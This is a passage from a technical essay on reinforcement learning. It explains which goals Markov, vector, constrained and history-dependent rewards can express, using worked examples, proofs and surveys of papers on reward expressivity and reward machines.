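Skalse and Abate prove two further results of the same kind. The first concerns risk. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution by transforming the original value with a curve that flattens out. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward's return is a curved function of another reward's return across all conceivable trajectories. The second result concerns what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as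 on what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking for such a task, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on what the agent could do.

### Three policies and a coin

Max-min and weighted sums can select different policies, as a small example shows. A robot serves two households, and a separate return measures how well it serves each. Its three deterministic policies are to spend the day on the first household, spend it on the second, or split the day between them and lose some time to travelling. The first two columns below give the returns, and the next three give the weighted sum when the first household has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$.

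| Policy | Household 1 | Household 2 | $w=0.3$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.7$ | Lower return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First household only | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second household only | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Divided day | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A max-min designer wants the divided day, but no $w$ between 0 and 1 selects it, because its weighted sum is always 0.45 and the better of the other two policies always reaches at least 0.5. Two negative weights would select it, but they would reward the robot for serving both households badly. If the robot spent less of the day travelling and each household got 0.55, weights between 0.45 and 0.55 would select the divided day, which still leaves the designer little room for error.

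The Pareto front consists of the policies that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scalar reward is not enough* that where the front bends inwards, no linear weighting favours the policies on it. The divided day is one of these policies, because it lies below the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which passes through (0.5, 0.5).

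Suppose the robot instead tosses a fair coin each morning to choose one household and spends the whole day there. Its expected returns are (0.5, 0.5). A designer who applies max-min to expected returns should prefer the coin toss to the divided day, since each household does better on average. Randomising fills in the inward bend, so she no longer wants the divided day, which no weighting could select.

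Fixed weights still cannot make the new favourite, tossing the coin, the only optimal policy. With equal weights, the coin has a weighted sum of 0.5, the same as visiting only the first household every day, so the agent has no reason to toss it. If $w$ rises to 0.51, visiting only the first household becomes strictly best. Skalse and Abate make the same point with rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing the three moves with equal probability the only optimal policy, because that policy is optimal only if each of the three moves is optimal too.

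A reward that depended on the past wouldn't remove this difficulty. Under any reward, the expected return of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected returns, so it can't exceed both. But the max-min designer considers the two one-household policies equally bad and a coin toss between them better than either. Her preferences violate the independence axiom, under which a gamble between two equally good options is as good as each of them. One may conclude either that she is irrational or that the axiom doesn't account for the fairness of giving each household a chance. Pitis acknowledges that the axiom has been debated.

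The designer may care about what happens each day rather than on average. Then the coin is a poor solution, since each day one household gets nothing, and the divided day is best again. A single number can express this goal. At the end of each day, the designer rewards the robot with the lower of the two households' totals, which is 0.45 for the divided day and 0 for a day that begins with the coin. This reward isn't a Markov reward on the robot's position, because it depends on everything the robot did that day. Whether one number can express "look after the worse-off household" therefore depends on whether the designer means each day or the average.

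### Limits and prices

Designers often think in terms of limits. A constrained Markov decision process lets them state one directly:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total of some cost, and $d$ is the most the designer will allow. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) recommends the format, arguing that real problems are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, by Roy, Girgis and colleagues, also proposes it as a way to specify behaviour, and illustrates the need with agents at OpenAI and the games company Ubisoft that behaved in ways nobody foresaw.

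A standard method for solving such problems converts the limit into a price. The method adds a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and has the agent maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary task with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The right $\lambda$ equals the extra return the agent could earn per unit of additional cost allowed if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. It is zero when the limit makes no difference to the agent.

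Suppose a delivery robot can take a narrow corridor, where a trip is worth 10 but the robot scuffs the wall one time in five, or a detour worth 6 with no scuffs. The designer allows an average of one scuff in twenty trips. The robot does best by taking the corridor on a randomly chosen quarter of its trips, which gives an average of 7 per trip. A corridor trip is worth 4 more than a detour and causes 0.2 scuffs on average, so a penalty of 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 per scuff makes the two routes equally good.

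A fixed penalty in place of the limit can't reliably produce this behaviour. With a penalty below 20 per scuff, the robot always takes the corridor and scuffs the wall four times as often as the designer allows. With a penalty above 20, it never takes the corridor and earns 6 per trip instead of 7. At exactly 20, every mixture of the two routes has the same value, so the robot has no incentive to take the corridor on a quarter of its trips rather than on half or all of them. A learning algorithm can instead raise the penalty while the robot exceeds the limit and lower it while the robot stays below. The penalty then hovers around 20, and the robot's average behaviour over training approaches the right mixture, but the robot no longer has one fixed reward. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a wider class of problems, which includes constrained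 ones, cannot be formulated with a stationary reward function, one that stays the same over time.

The break-even penalty for a scuff also changes from building to building. If the designer chooses a penalty of 30, the robot stays out of the corridor and within the limit in the first building. In a second building, the detour is longer and worth only 2. The break-even penalty there is 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40, so 30 is too low. The corridor is worth 10 − 6 = 4 after the penalty, so the robot takes it on every trip and breaks the limit, even though the instruction "no more than one scuff in twenty trips" is still correct in both buildings.

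Skalse and Abate report a result by Miura (2022), who defines a task by a set of good policies and a set of bad ones. A constrained process expresses the task if it permits all the good policies and none of the bad ones, while a Markov reward expresses it if it makes all the good policies optimal and none of the bad ones. Miura shows that constrained processes can express strictly more of these tasks than Markov rewards can.

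A designer who sets a limit on scuffs doesn't have to decide how many parcels a scuff is worth, but a limit isn't always closer to what she wants than a penalty. Suppose the detour in a third building were so long that the robot delivered almost nothing. To keep to a limit of one scuff in twenty, the robot would have to give up a huge number of parcels for each scuff it avoided, and the designer might prefer to repaint the wall. With a penalty, the robot would take the corridor. If every route scuffs walls too often, no policy satisfies the limit, while a penalty still ranks the routes. A fixed limit suits a designer whose tolerance for scuffs doesn't depend on how many parcels the robot fails to deliver by avoiding them, and a fixed penalty suits one who would trade scuffs for parcels at the same rate in every building.

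### "Reward is enough" and the reply

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the most prominent case for a single number. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it hid them, and social skill to mislead thieves. Their reward is explicitly a scalar, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case and say its solutions don't usually generalise.

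Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar rewards are a special case of vector rewards, not the reverse. A scalar is a vector with one component, so an agent built for vector rewards can also handle a single reward, whereas collapsing a vector into one number loses information. Their example is a self-driving car trained on a reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, someone has to redefine the reward and retrain the car. A car that has kept the components separate and learned good policies for many weightings can switch policies at once.

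They also argue from inexpressible goals, citing the inward bends of the Pareto front and strict priority. This argument is weaker against Silver and colleagues than it first appears. Skalse and Abate's proofs apply to Markov rewards on a fixed set of states, but *Reward is enough* lets the environment, and therefore the reward, depend on the whole history. The scalar reward could then be the lower of two totals, given at the end of the day. It could also grow more and more slowly with the day's total, which would make an agent cautious. Even so, no scalar reward can express max-min over expected returns, as the coin example shows, or strict priority if the agent may randomise.

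A vector of rewards doesn't remove the trade-off either. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with several rewards still has to make decisions based on them, and they use a separate utility function for this. The designer must supply this function, just as she must supply the arbitrator's reward in Arbi-Q, but it needn't be linear, and she can inspect it and change it without retraining the agent. After an accident, an agent with separate objectives can report which trade-off it made and what it would have done under another, while an agent with one reward can report only that its action scored highest.

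Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides address different questions. Silver and colleagues are concerned with abilities rather than goals, and they suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects and ends up persuading people to help, quarrying new pebbles and founding a corporation. If they are right, a reward can produce great ability without specifying much about what anyone wants. Vamplew and colleagues find the example "strikingly similar" to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They conclude that even if a scalar reward is enough for intelligence, it is not enough for intelligence that serves human aims. They concede that the practical difficulty of writing a good scalar reward does not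 refute a theoretical hypothesis. The difficulty lies with designers, and a vector of badly chosen rewards would convey their intent no better.

### The case for a common currency

The best argument for a common currency is that, however rewards are written, an agent with several goals has to act, and each action gives up some of one goal for some of another. If the agent's choices are consistent, an observer can work out the rates at which it trades. This applies even to people who say they refuse to trade. The designer who limited scuffs to one in twenty never assigned a weight to scuffs, yet in the first building she gives up 20 units of delivery for each scuff avoided. On this view, a designer who writes down her exchange rates makes explicit what any consistent set of choices already contains.

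Animals seem to support the argument. A foraging bird has to weigh food against predators, and behavioural ecologists commonly measure both in one unit, expected reproductive success. Silver and colleagues also treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal behind natural intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues reply that evolution selects for reproduction, but the animal need not represent it. Hunger, thirst, pain and social attachment drive the animal's behaviour, and acting on them leads to reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues grant that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain region involved in assigning value, may contain "something like a 'common currency'". But food has a higher value there when the animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty, so the exchange rate keeps changing. In their view, this limits any account with a single objective.

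A changing exchange rate is weak evidence against a common currency. People pay more for water in a desert, but they pay in the same money. If the state includes how hungry the animal is, one reward function can make a meal worth 1 to a well-fed animal and 10 to a starving one. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and infer that one signal couldn't combine the two. A reward with a large penalty for each second of pain and a small one for each hour of hunger would produce that difference in urgency.

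The argument shows that a consistent chooser has exchange rates, but not that those rates are constant. The exchange rate for scuffs was 20 in one building and 40 in the next, although the designer's rule never changed. A max-min designer gives all the weight to one household until the other falls behind. Fixed weights require a constant rate between the objectives as the designer has defined them. If the rate varies, she has to build the variation into the objectives themselves, as with the hungry animal, and to do that she must know in advance what the rate depends on.

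The argument also starts from choices somebody has already made. An ecologist can estimate how a bird trades off food against danger by watching where it feeds, but a designer who has never had to choose between a scuffed wall and a dropped fork has no past choices from which to estimate that trade-off.

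## Which goals cannot be expressed by a reward on the current state?

A robot starts in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor, with room A at the left end and room B at the right. Its task is to visit A and then B. This is a single goal, so the designer faces no trade-off, but no Markov reward on the robot's position makes the intended behaviour the only optimal one.

The robot passes through the starting cell twice and should go left the first time and right the second. A deterministic stationary policy takes the same action on both visits, so it can't do this. Yet at least one such policy is optimal in any decision process with finitely many states and actions, a Markov reward and a discount factor below 1. This is because the rewards the robot can still collect depend only on the cell it is in. If going left is best on the first visit, it is also best on the second, so a robot that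 shuttles between A and the starting cell forever earns at least as much as one that does the task.

The designer can at best make the intended behavior tie with others. If entering either room gives 1 and every other move gives 0, visiting A and then B is optimal, but so are visiting B first and never visiting B. Skalse and Abate use the same fact about stationary policies to explain why Markov rewards can't express max-min. An agent choosing between a unit of one reward and a unit of another may need to know how much of each it already has.

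Adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot has been to A solves the corridor problem. The starting cell then counts as two states, and the designer can reward entering B only when the bit is set.

Many ordinary instructions depend on the past. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove) gives the example of a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. A reward for every delivery would encourage the robot to bring coffee that nobody wants. Even "do this once" can depend on history. If the designer rewards every step on which a goal holds, the robot has a reason to keep the goal true. To reward only the first such step, the designer needs a record of whether the goal has held before.

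### Inducing a behaviour and conveying a task

In the gridworld with lava and water, a Markov reward with a large penalty for water can keep the robot dry, which is acceptable behaviour. But it doesn't convey the whole task, under which the robot may also wade if it dries off before recharging. A reward that conveyed the task would distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour exactly as the designer does.

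A Markov reward can single out any one deterministic stationary policy, so it can fail only when it has to express more than that.

A Markov reward gives a wet robot and a dry robot the same reward for the same final move onto the charger. Their total rewards can differ because the wet robot has already received the penalty for water, but this isn't enough to convey the drying rule. To see why, suppose that a water tile, a drying tile, a plain tile and a charger all open off one junction. The robot visits two side tiles, returning to the junction each time, and then goes to the charger. Let $w$, $d$ and $p$ be the discounted rewards from a round trip to the water tile, the drying tile and the plain tile. A round trip takes two moves, so the rewards from the second trip are multiplied by $\gamma^2$.

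| Round trips, in order | Acceptable? | Return before charging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, plain | Yes | $p + \gamma^2 p$ |
| Water, drying | Yes | $w + \gamma^2 d$ |
| Water, plain | No | $w + \gamma^2 p$ |
| Drying, water | No | $d + \gamma^2 w$ |

Both acceptable trajectories should have higher returns than either unacceptable one. For "plain, plain" to beat "water, plain", $p$ must be larger than $w$. For "water, drying" to beat "water, plain", $d$ must be larger than $p$, and therefore larger than $w$. But for "water, drying" to beat "drying, water", $w$ must be larger than $d$. No Markov reward on positions meets all three conditions, even if it also depends on the action and the next position.

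### Three definitions of a task

Abel and colleagues study the problem in general. They hold the environment fixed, including its states, its transition probabilities and the discount factor, and they compare deterministic stationary policies by their expected return from the starting state. They define a task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must share the highest return. In a looser version, their returns may differ as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy.
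- An ordering of policies. Alice, the designer, may pick out a few excellent policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and leave the rest unranked. The returns must agree with her ranking.
- An ordering of trajectories of a given length. For example, Alice may want the agent to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each of its definitions of a task, some task in some environment cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Such tasks require distinguishing between policies whose returns depend on each other. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the robot's coordinates. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down, and no Markov reward gives these four higher returns than all the others.

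### The two-state proof

The proof uses a smaller task with two states and two actions, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues compare it to XOR, the logical operation "one or the other but not both". Suppose that either action takes the agent from its current state to the other one. In the starting state, actions 1 and 2 give rewards $a$ and $b$, and in the other state they give $c$ and $d$. Up to a shared factor of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, the four policies have these returns:

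| Action in starting state | Action in other state | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Yes | $a + \gamma d$ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | $b + \gamma c$ |
| 1 | 1 | No | $a + \gamma c$ |
| 2 | 2 | No | $b + \gamma d$ |

The two acceptable returns add up to $a + b + \gamma c + \gamma d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies do better than both unacceptable ones. Without their shared factor, the four policy returns are the returns of the four possible two-step trajectories, so the example also proves the theorem for orderings of trajectories.

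Abel and colleagues argue more generally that whether an action is optimal in one state can't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, so all four policies are optimal. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't change this.

If only "2 in both states" is unacceptable, the strict version still fails, because giving the other three policies equal returns forces the fourth to have the same return. The looser version works with, for example, a reward of 1 for action 1, 0 for action 2 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The three acceptable policies then have returns of about 10, 5.3 and 4.7, and the unacceptable one has a return of 0.

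Abel and colleagues' appendix also contains a quick test. If a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, one can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. This holds because a policy that isn't optimal can always be improved by changing its action in a single state, and any policy at least as good as an acceptable one must also be acceptable. The two XOR policies fail the test because they differ in both states, and "always left" and "always up" fail because they differ in every cell.

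Every finite environment in which at least two states offer a choice of actions has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, because a set of two policies that differ in exactly two states always fails the test. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as covering every finite environment. This is slightly too strong, since in an environment with one state a reward can make any chosen set of actions optimal.

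### Finding a reward by linear programming

Abel and colleagues also provide a method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For each policy, it computes the expected discounted action counts from Skalse and Abate's proof, which turn rewards into an expected return. Because the counts are known, every requirement on the returns becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique for such systems, can solve them.

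For a set of acceptable policies in the strict version, the program is

$$\max_{R,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(g) = J_R(g_0), \qquad J_R(f) + \varepsilon \le J_R(g_0).$$

Here $g_0$ is one acceptable policy, $g$ is each of the other acceptable policies, and $f$ is each unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in a single state. $\varepsilon$ is the margin by which the acceptable policies outperform the unacceptable ones. If the largest possible margin is positive, the program has found a reward that expresses the task. In the XOR task, adding the inequalities for the two unacceptable policies shows that $\varepsilon$ can't be above zero, so the program reports failure.

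The program can leave out more distant policies. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours, meaning policies that differ from it in a single state. A sequence of single-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and the last policy before the sequence enters the acceptable set is a neighbour of an acceptable policy. If all such neighbours are worse than the acceptable policies, so are the policies further away.

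The method's computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of the task description. But a description that ranks every policy can be enormous, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The method also needs to choose rewards from an unlimited range of values. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward function fits a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

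Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the method to detect when a description of the state is insufficient for a task. To find out whether a suitable reward exists, a designer must supply the transition probabilities and say which policies are acceptable. That is already much of the work of finding a reward, so the method is less useful to a designer who doesn't yet know how to do the task.

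Abel and colleagues tested a reward designed this way on the grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slips sideways 35% of the time. They accepted only two very cautious policies. Under these policies, when the robot is in a cell beside the fire, it makes a safe move at right angles to the direction of travel and makes progress by slipping. Over 50 runs of 250 short episodes, a Q-learning agent with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues don't consider either result better, since the two rewards convey different objectives.

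### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To estimate how often Markov rewards fail, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the linear program on each set. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread" of the acceptable policies, or how much they differ from one another.

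In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the tasks. They could express clearly more under the looser definition than under the strict one. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and the most striking drop came as those policies became more spread out. When the spread is zero, the set contains a single policy, which is the easiest case. Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples, though they warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they used.

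The experiment is weaker evidence about the tasks designers actually have. If every policy visits every state, the strict version can express a set of acceptable policies exactly when the set amounts to a list of permitted actions for each state, with a free choice among them. With four states and three actions, there are 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 such sets, out of more than $10^{24}$ possible sets of policies. A randomly drawn set will seldom have this form unless it is very small, but people often give instructions that do, such as "never step on red". Designers are more likely to run into trouble with particular kinds of instruction, such as those about order or responding to requests.

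### Which failures matter in practice?

Some inexpressible tasks distinguish between policies that produce the same behaviour. In another two-state example from Abel and colleagues, the agent never reaches the second state, but the designer accepts only one of two policies that differ in what they would do there. No reward can give the two policies different returns, because they produce the same trajectories. This is hardly a fault in the reward unless something can put the agent in the second state. Abel and colleagues note that the XOR task would still be inexpressible if acceptable policies had to have higher returns from every state, not just from the start.

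The task of always moving in the same direction is partly one of these cases. Suppose the robot starts in a known cell and its moves always succeed. If it keeps going left, it never enters the cells to the right of its start, so changing the policy in those cells doesn't change the return. A Markov reward can still express the robot's visible behaviour, because its position shows which way it set off. The designer penalises every move except left in the cells directly to the left of the start, every move except up in the cells directly above it, and so on. The problem is more serious if the robot can start anywhere or sometimes slips sideways, because it may then pass through the same cell while heading left or while heading up. If both moves are optimal in all such cells, any mixture of them is optimal too.

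The strict version of the three-policy example fails only because it requires the three policies to be exactly equally good. A designer who considers all three acceptable rarely needs that.

The remaining examples are more substantial, but a reward can express these goals once the state includes the right fact about the past. For the corridor, the state must record whether the robot has visited A, and for the drying rule, whether it is wet. For the XOR task and the grid, the state only has to include the last action. The designer can then reward the agent for switching actions in the XOR task and for repeating its last action on the grid.

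Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that their theorem depends on the Markov restriction. They reply that a reward based on history raises the question of whether the state space must change too, and that it is natural to study Markov rewards once the environment is given. On this reading, the theorem is about whether a task fits a particular description of the state, and doesn't show that numerical rewards can't express these goals. How much the theorem matters then depends on whether the designer knows what to add to the state and how much difficulty the addition causes.

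### Goals that memory does not fix

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that remains inexpressible even if the reward can depend on the whole trajectory. The designer wants a certain outcome to have at least some minimum probability and doesn't care how far the probability exceeds it. Suppose she wants the robot to follow the drying rule with a probability of at least 0.9. If a trajectory that follows the rule is worth $u$ and one that breaks it is worth $v$, a policy that follows it with probability $q$ has an expected value of

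$$v + q(u - v).$$

As $q$ increases, this value rises or falls at a constant rate or stays the same, so it can't be constant above 0.9 and lower below 0.9. Applying a step function after taking the expectation would produce the required ranking, but the result would no longer be an expected sum of rewards. A complete record of one run doesn't help either, because this goal concerns how the robot behaves across many possible runs.

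*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) draws a related distinction between two kinds of objective in convex reinforcement learning, which evaluates how an agent distributes its visits among states. Objectives based on the average over infinitely many runs can express more orderings of policies than an ordinary reward can, but not every ordering of trajectories. Objectives based on a finite number of runs handle trajectories naturally but cannot express some orderings of policies.

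### Other ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, several rewards combined by a function, and linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "visit A before B". They call one method at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. They determine this for all 289 ordered pairs and find that no method is both at least as expressive as all the others and easy to optimise. For example, linear temporal logic can express rankings that Markov rewards can't. But it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't.

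The corridor illustrates another of their results. Suppose that from the starting cell the robot goes left with probability $q$ and right otherwise, and that the task ends when it reaches B. If $q$ is below 1, the robot eventually reaches B, and it succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that it visits A first. At $q = 1$ it never turns right, so it always fails. Temporal logic can rank these policies by their probability of success, but no discounted Markov reward can, because its expected return changes continuously with $q$ and so can't keep rising as $q$ approaches 1 and then suddenly drop at $q = 1$. Subramani and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward.

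This result is compatible with the claim that one bit of memory solves the corridor, because the two concern different policies. Subramani and colleagues rank stationary policies, which do not depend on the memory even when the reward does. A robot whose policy can use the extra bit solves the corridor by going left and then right. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons change when policies may depend on history, and they leave a full comparison to later work.

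Miura studied constrained tasks, in which several rewards each have a minimum acceptable return. The XOR task can be expressed this way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each use of action 1, another gives 1 for each use of action 2, and both returns must be at least 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two acceptable policies have returns of about 5.3 on one reward and 4.7 on the other, while each unacceptable policy has 10 on one and 0 on the other. But Subramani and colleagues report that Miura also found sets of acceptable policies that even several rewards can't express.

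Some preferences can't be expressed by a single reward number, however much information the state contains. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need a reward with two components, one of which has strict priority over the other. It also shows that optimal policies for this two-part reward keep many of the convenient properties they have under a single reward, which they don't when the second objective is a constraint.

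Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it represents to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. Most of the alternatives they survey, including average rewards, constraints and temporal logic, can express more than Markov rewards. Abel and Ho explain that Markov rewards remain popular because they work with dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Many planning and learning algorithms depend on this. Some of the most expressive methods are much harder to use. For example, Subramani and colleagues note that to rank policies by any function of how often they make each move, a method that combines several expected returns needs one reward function for every combination of state, action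 and next state. An environment with four states and three actions would need 48.

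## What does it cost to add memory to the state?

The standard reply to the memory objection is to add the relevant facts about the past to the state, such as whether the robot is wet. In general, the designer chooses a memory $m$ and a rule $\delta$ that updates it after every step:

$$m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has just entered. If the task also depends on what the agent did, the rule can use the last action too. The pair $(s_t, m_t)$ becomes the new state, and researchers call this change *state augmentation*.

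A suitable memory exists for any reward that depends on the history, because the designer could always store the whole history. But that memory may be enormous, the agent may learn more slowly, and somebody has to know what to store.

### The "curse of history"

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-based value iteration*, coined the phrase "curse of history" for a different problem, planning when the agent can't observe its state directly. In their largest test, a robot hunts an opponent it sees only when both are in the same cell. The robot plans with a belief, which is a list of probabilities for where the opponent might be, and every sequence of actions and observations can lead to a different belief. With 5 actions and 30 possible observations, there can be up to 150 sequences after one step and about 76 billion after five. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* notes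 that many such problems are intractable even with few states, actions and observations.

Pineau and colleagues made the laser-tag problem manageable by planning only for a limited set of beliefs that the robot can reach. They also pointed out that a problem with many states may still have few relevant histories. Defenders of state augmentation make roughly the same argument about rewards.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues apply the phrase to rewards, where the growth is still exponential but the robot has a different reason to remember. The laser-tag robot needs its past observations as evidence about something it can't see now. The gridworld robot can see its tile, and needs the past only because the task refers to it. The task therefore determines what this robot has to store, which may be a couple of yes-or-no facts rather than a long list of probabilities.

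### How much memory does a task need?

Suppose the robot moves on a grid of 25 tiles and takes one of 4 actions at each step. There are 100 combinations of tile and action per step, and so up to $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ sequences of 20 steps. Most of these are impossible because the robot can't jump across the grid. If it starts on a known tile and its moves never fail, its actions determine its route, but that still leaves $4^{20}$ sequences, or about a trillion. The task needs only two bits of memory, which increase the number of states from 25 to 100.

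Each sub-task that needs its own independent bit doubles the number of states. Ten such sub-tasks require $25 \times 2^{10} = 25{,}600$ states, which a computer can handle easily, but thirty require about 27 billion. The number of states therefore becomes very large when the designer stores everything, combines many sub-tasks, or doesn't know what to store and has to keep whatever might matter.

### Constructing the expanded states

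Finding a compact memory by hand can take "considerable cleverness", according to Bacchus and colleagues, who automated the work in 1996. The designer writes each reward as a formula in a backward-looking temporal logic, which refers only to what has happened so far. Their algorithm then works out which facts about the past the formula depends on. For example, their coffee-delivery robot earns nothing unless it is delivering coffee now, and when it is, the only relevant fact about the past is whether there was a request. The algorithm adds these facts to the original states as labels, and ordinary planning methods can solve the expanded problem.

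Later work usually represents the memory as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them in response to events. If an episode in the gridworld ends when the robot first reaches a charger or touches lava, four memory states are enough for the whole task. The table gives the next memory state for each type of tile the robot enters.

| Memory state | Water | Drying tile | Charger | Lava | Plain tile |
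|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Succeeded | Failed | Dry |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Failed | Wet |

The designer gives a reward of 1 for the move from "dry" to "succeeded" and 0 for everything else. A robot that wades through water and comes back to a junction is in the state (junction, wet), not (junction, dry). A stationary policy can therefore send a wet robot from the junction to a drying tile and a dry robot straight to the charger.

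The expanded problem is the product of the original decision process and the automaton. Its states are all pairs of a tile and a memory state, and its transition probabilities are

$$P(s', m' \mid s, m, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\cdot P(m' \mid m, s').$$

The first factor is the original probability of moving from tile $s$ to tile $s'$. The second is 1 if the automaton moves from $m$ to $m'$ when the robot enters $s'$, and 0 otherwise. The agent can update the memory as it moves, so it doesn't have to write out this product in advance.

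De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, cite a result by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi that solving the product loses nothing. Every policy for the expanded states corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original ones that earns the same rewards, and vice versa. The paper calls the number of additional states the "state overhead". Here it is 75, including some states that never occur, such as being dry on a water tile.

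If several rewards each have their own automaton, the sizes of the automata multiply. De Giacomo and colleagues show that merging them into one machine that outputs only the total reward sometimes makes the memory exponentially smaller and never makes it larger. For example, suppose one rule gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot is wet and another gives 1 for every step it is dry. The total is always 1, so the merged machine needs no memory. Multiplying one of the rewards by ten makes the total depend on wetness again, so the machine needs one bit to track whether the robot is wet. The memory saved by merging depends on the scales of the rewards, so merging relies on a common currency.

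### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, uses a definition in which the machine's current state and the latest event select a Markov reward function, which then computes the reward. The programmer also has to supply a labelling function that turns raw observations into events such as "got wood", which may be hard if the agent sees only pixels.

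In one of their examples, set in a world that resembles the game Minecraft, the agent should make a bridge by collecting wood and iron in either order and then using a factory. Five machine states are enough: nothing collected, only wood, only iron, both, and finished. The machine doesn't store the order of collection because it doesn't matter.

Camacho and colleagues propose reward machines as a common format, so that programmers can write a task as a regular expression or in one of several temporal logics and have software translate it into a machine. In the worst case, however, the translation from forward-looking temporal logic is doubly exponential. Ignoring constants, a formula of length $n$ may need $2^{2^n}$ machine states, which is 65,536 for $n = 4$ and more than 4 billion for $n = 5$. The number of different combinations of requirements that a formula can leave outstanding may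 grow exponentially with its length, and the automaton has to track which sets of these combinations are still possible, which adds the second exponential. Camacho and colleagues report that translation tools nevertheless work well in practice.

The backward-looking logic of Bacchus and colleagues has a better worst case. Whether a formula in this logic is true now depends only on the current state and on which parts of the formula were true one step ago. Storing one bit for each part is therefore enough, so a formula with $n$ parts needs at most $2^n$ memory states.

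### Sharing experience between memory states

Adding even a small memory to the state can slow learning. Suppose a dry robot has learned that moving north from the junction usually works but sometimes makes it slip sideways. If the robot treats (junction, dry) and (junction, wet) as unrelated states, it has to learn this again when wet, even though being wet doesn't affect how it moves.

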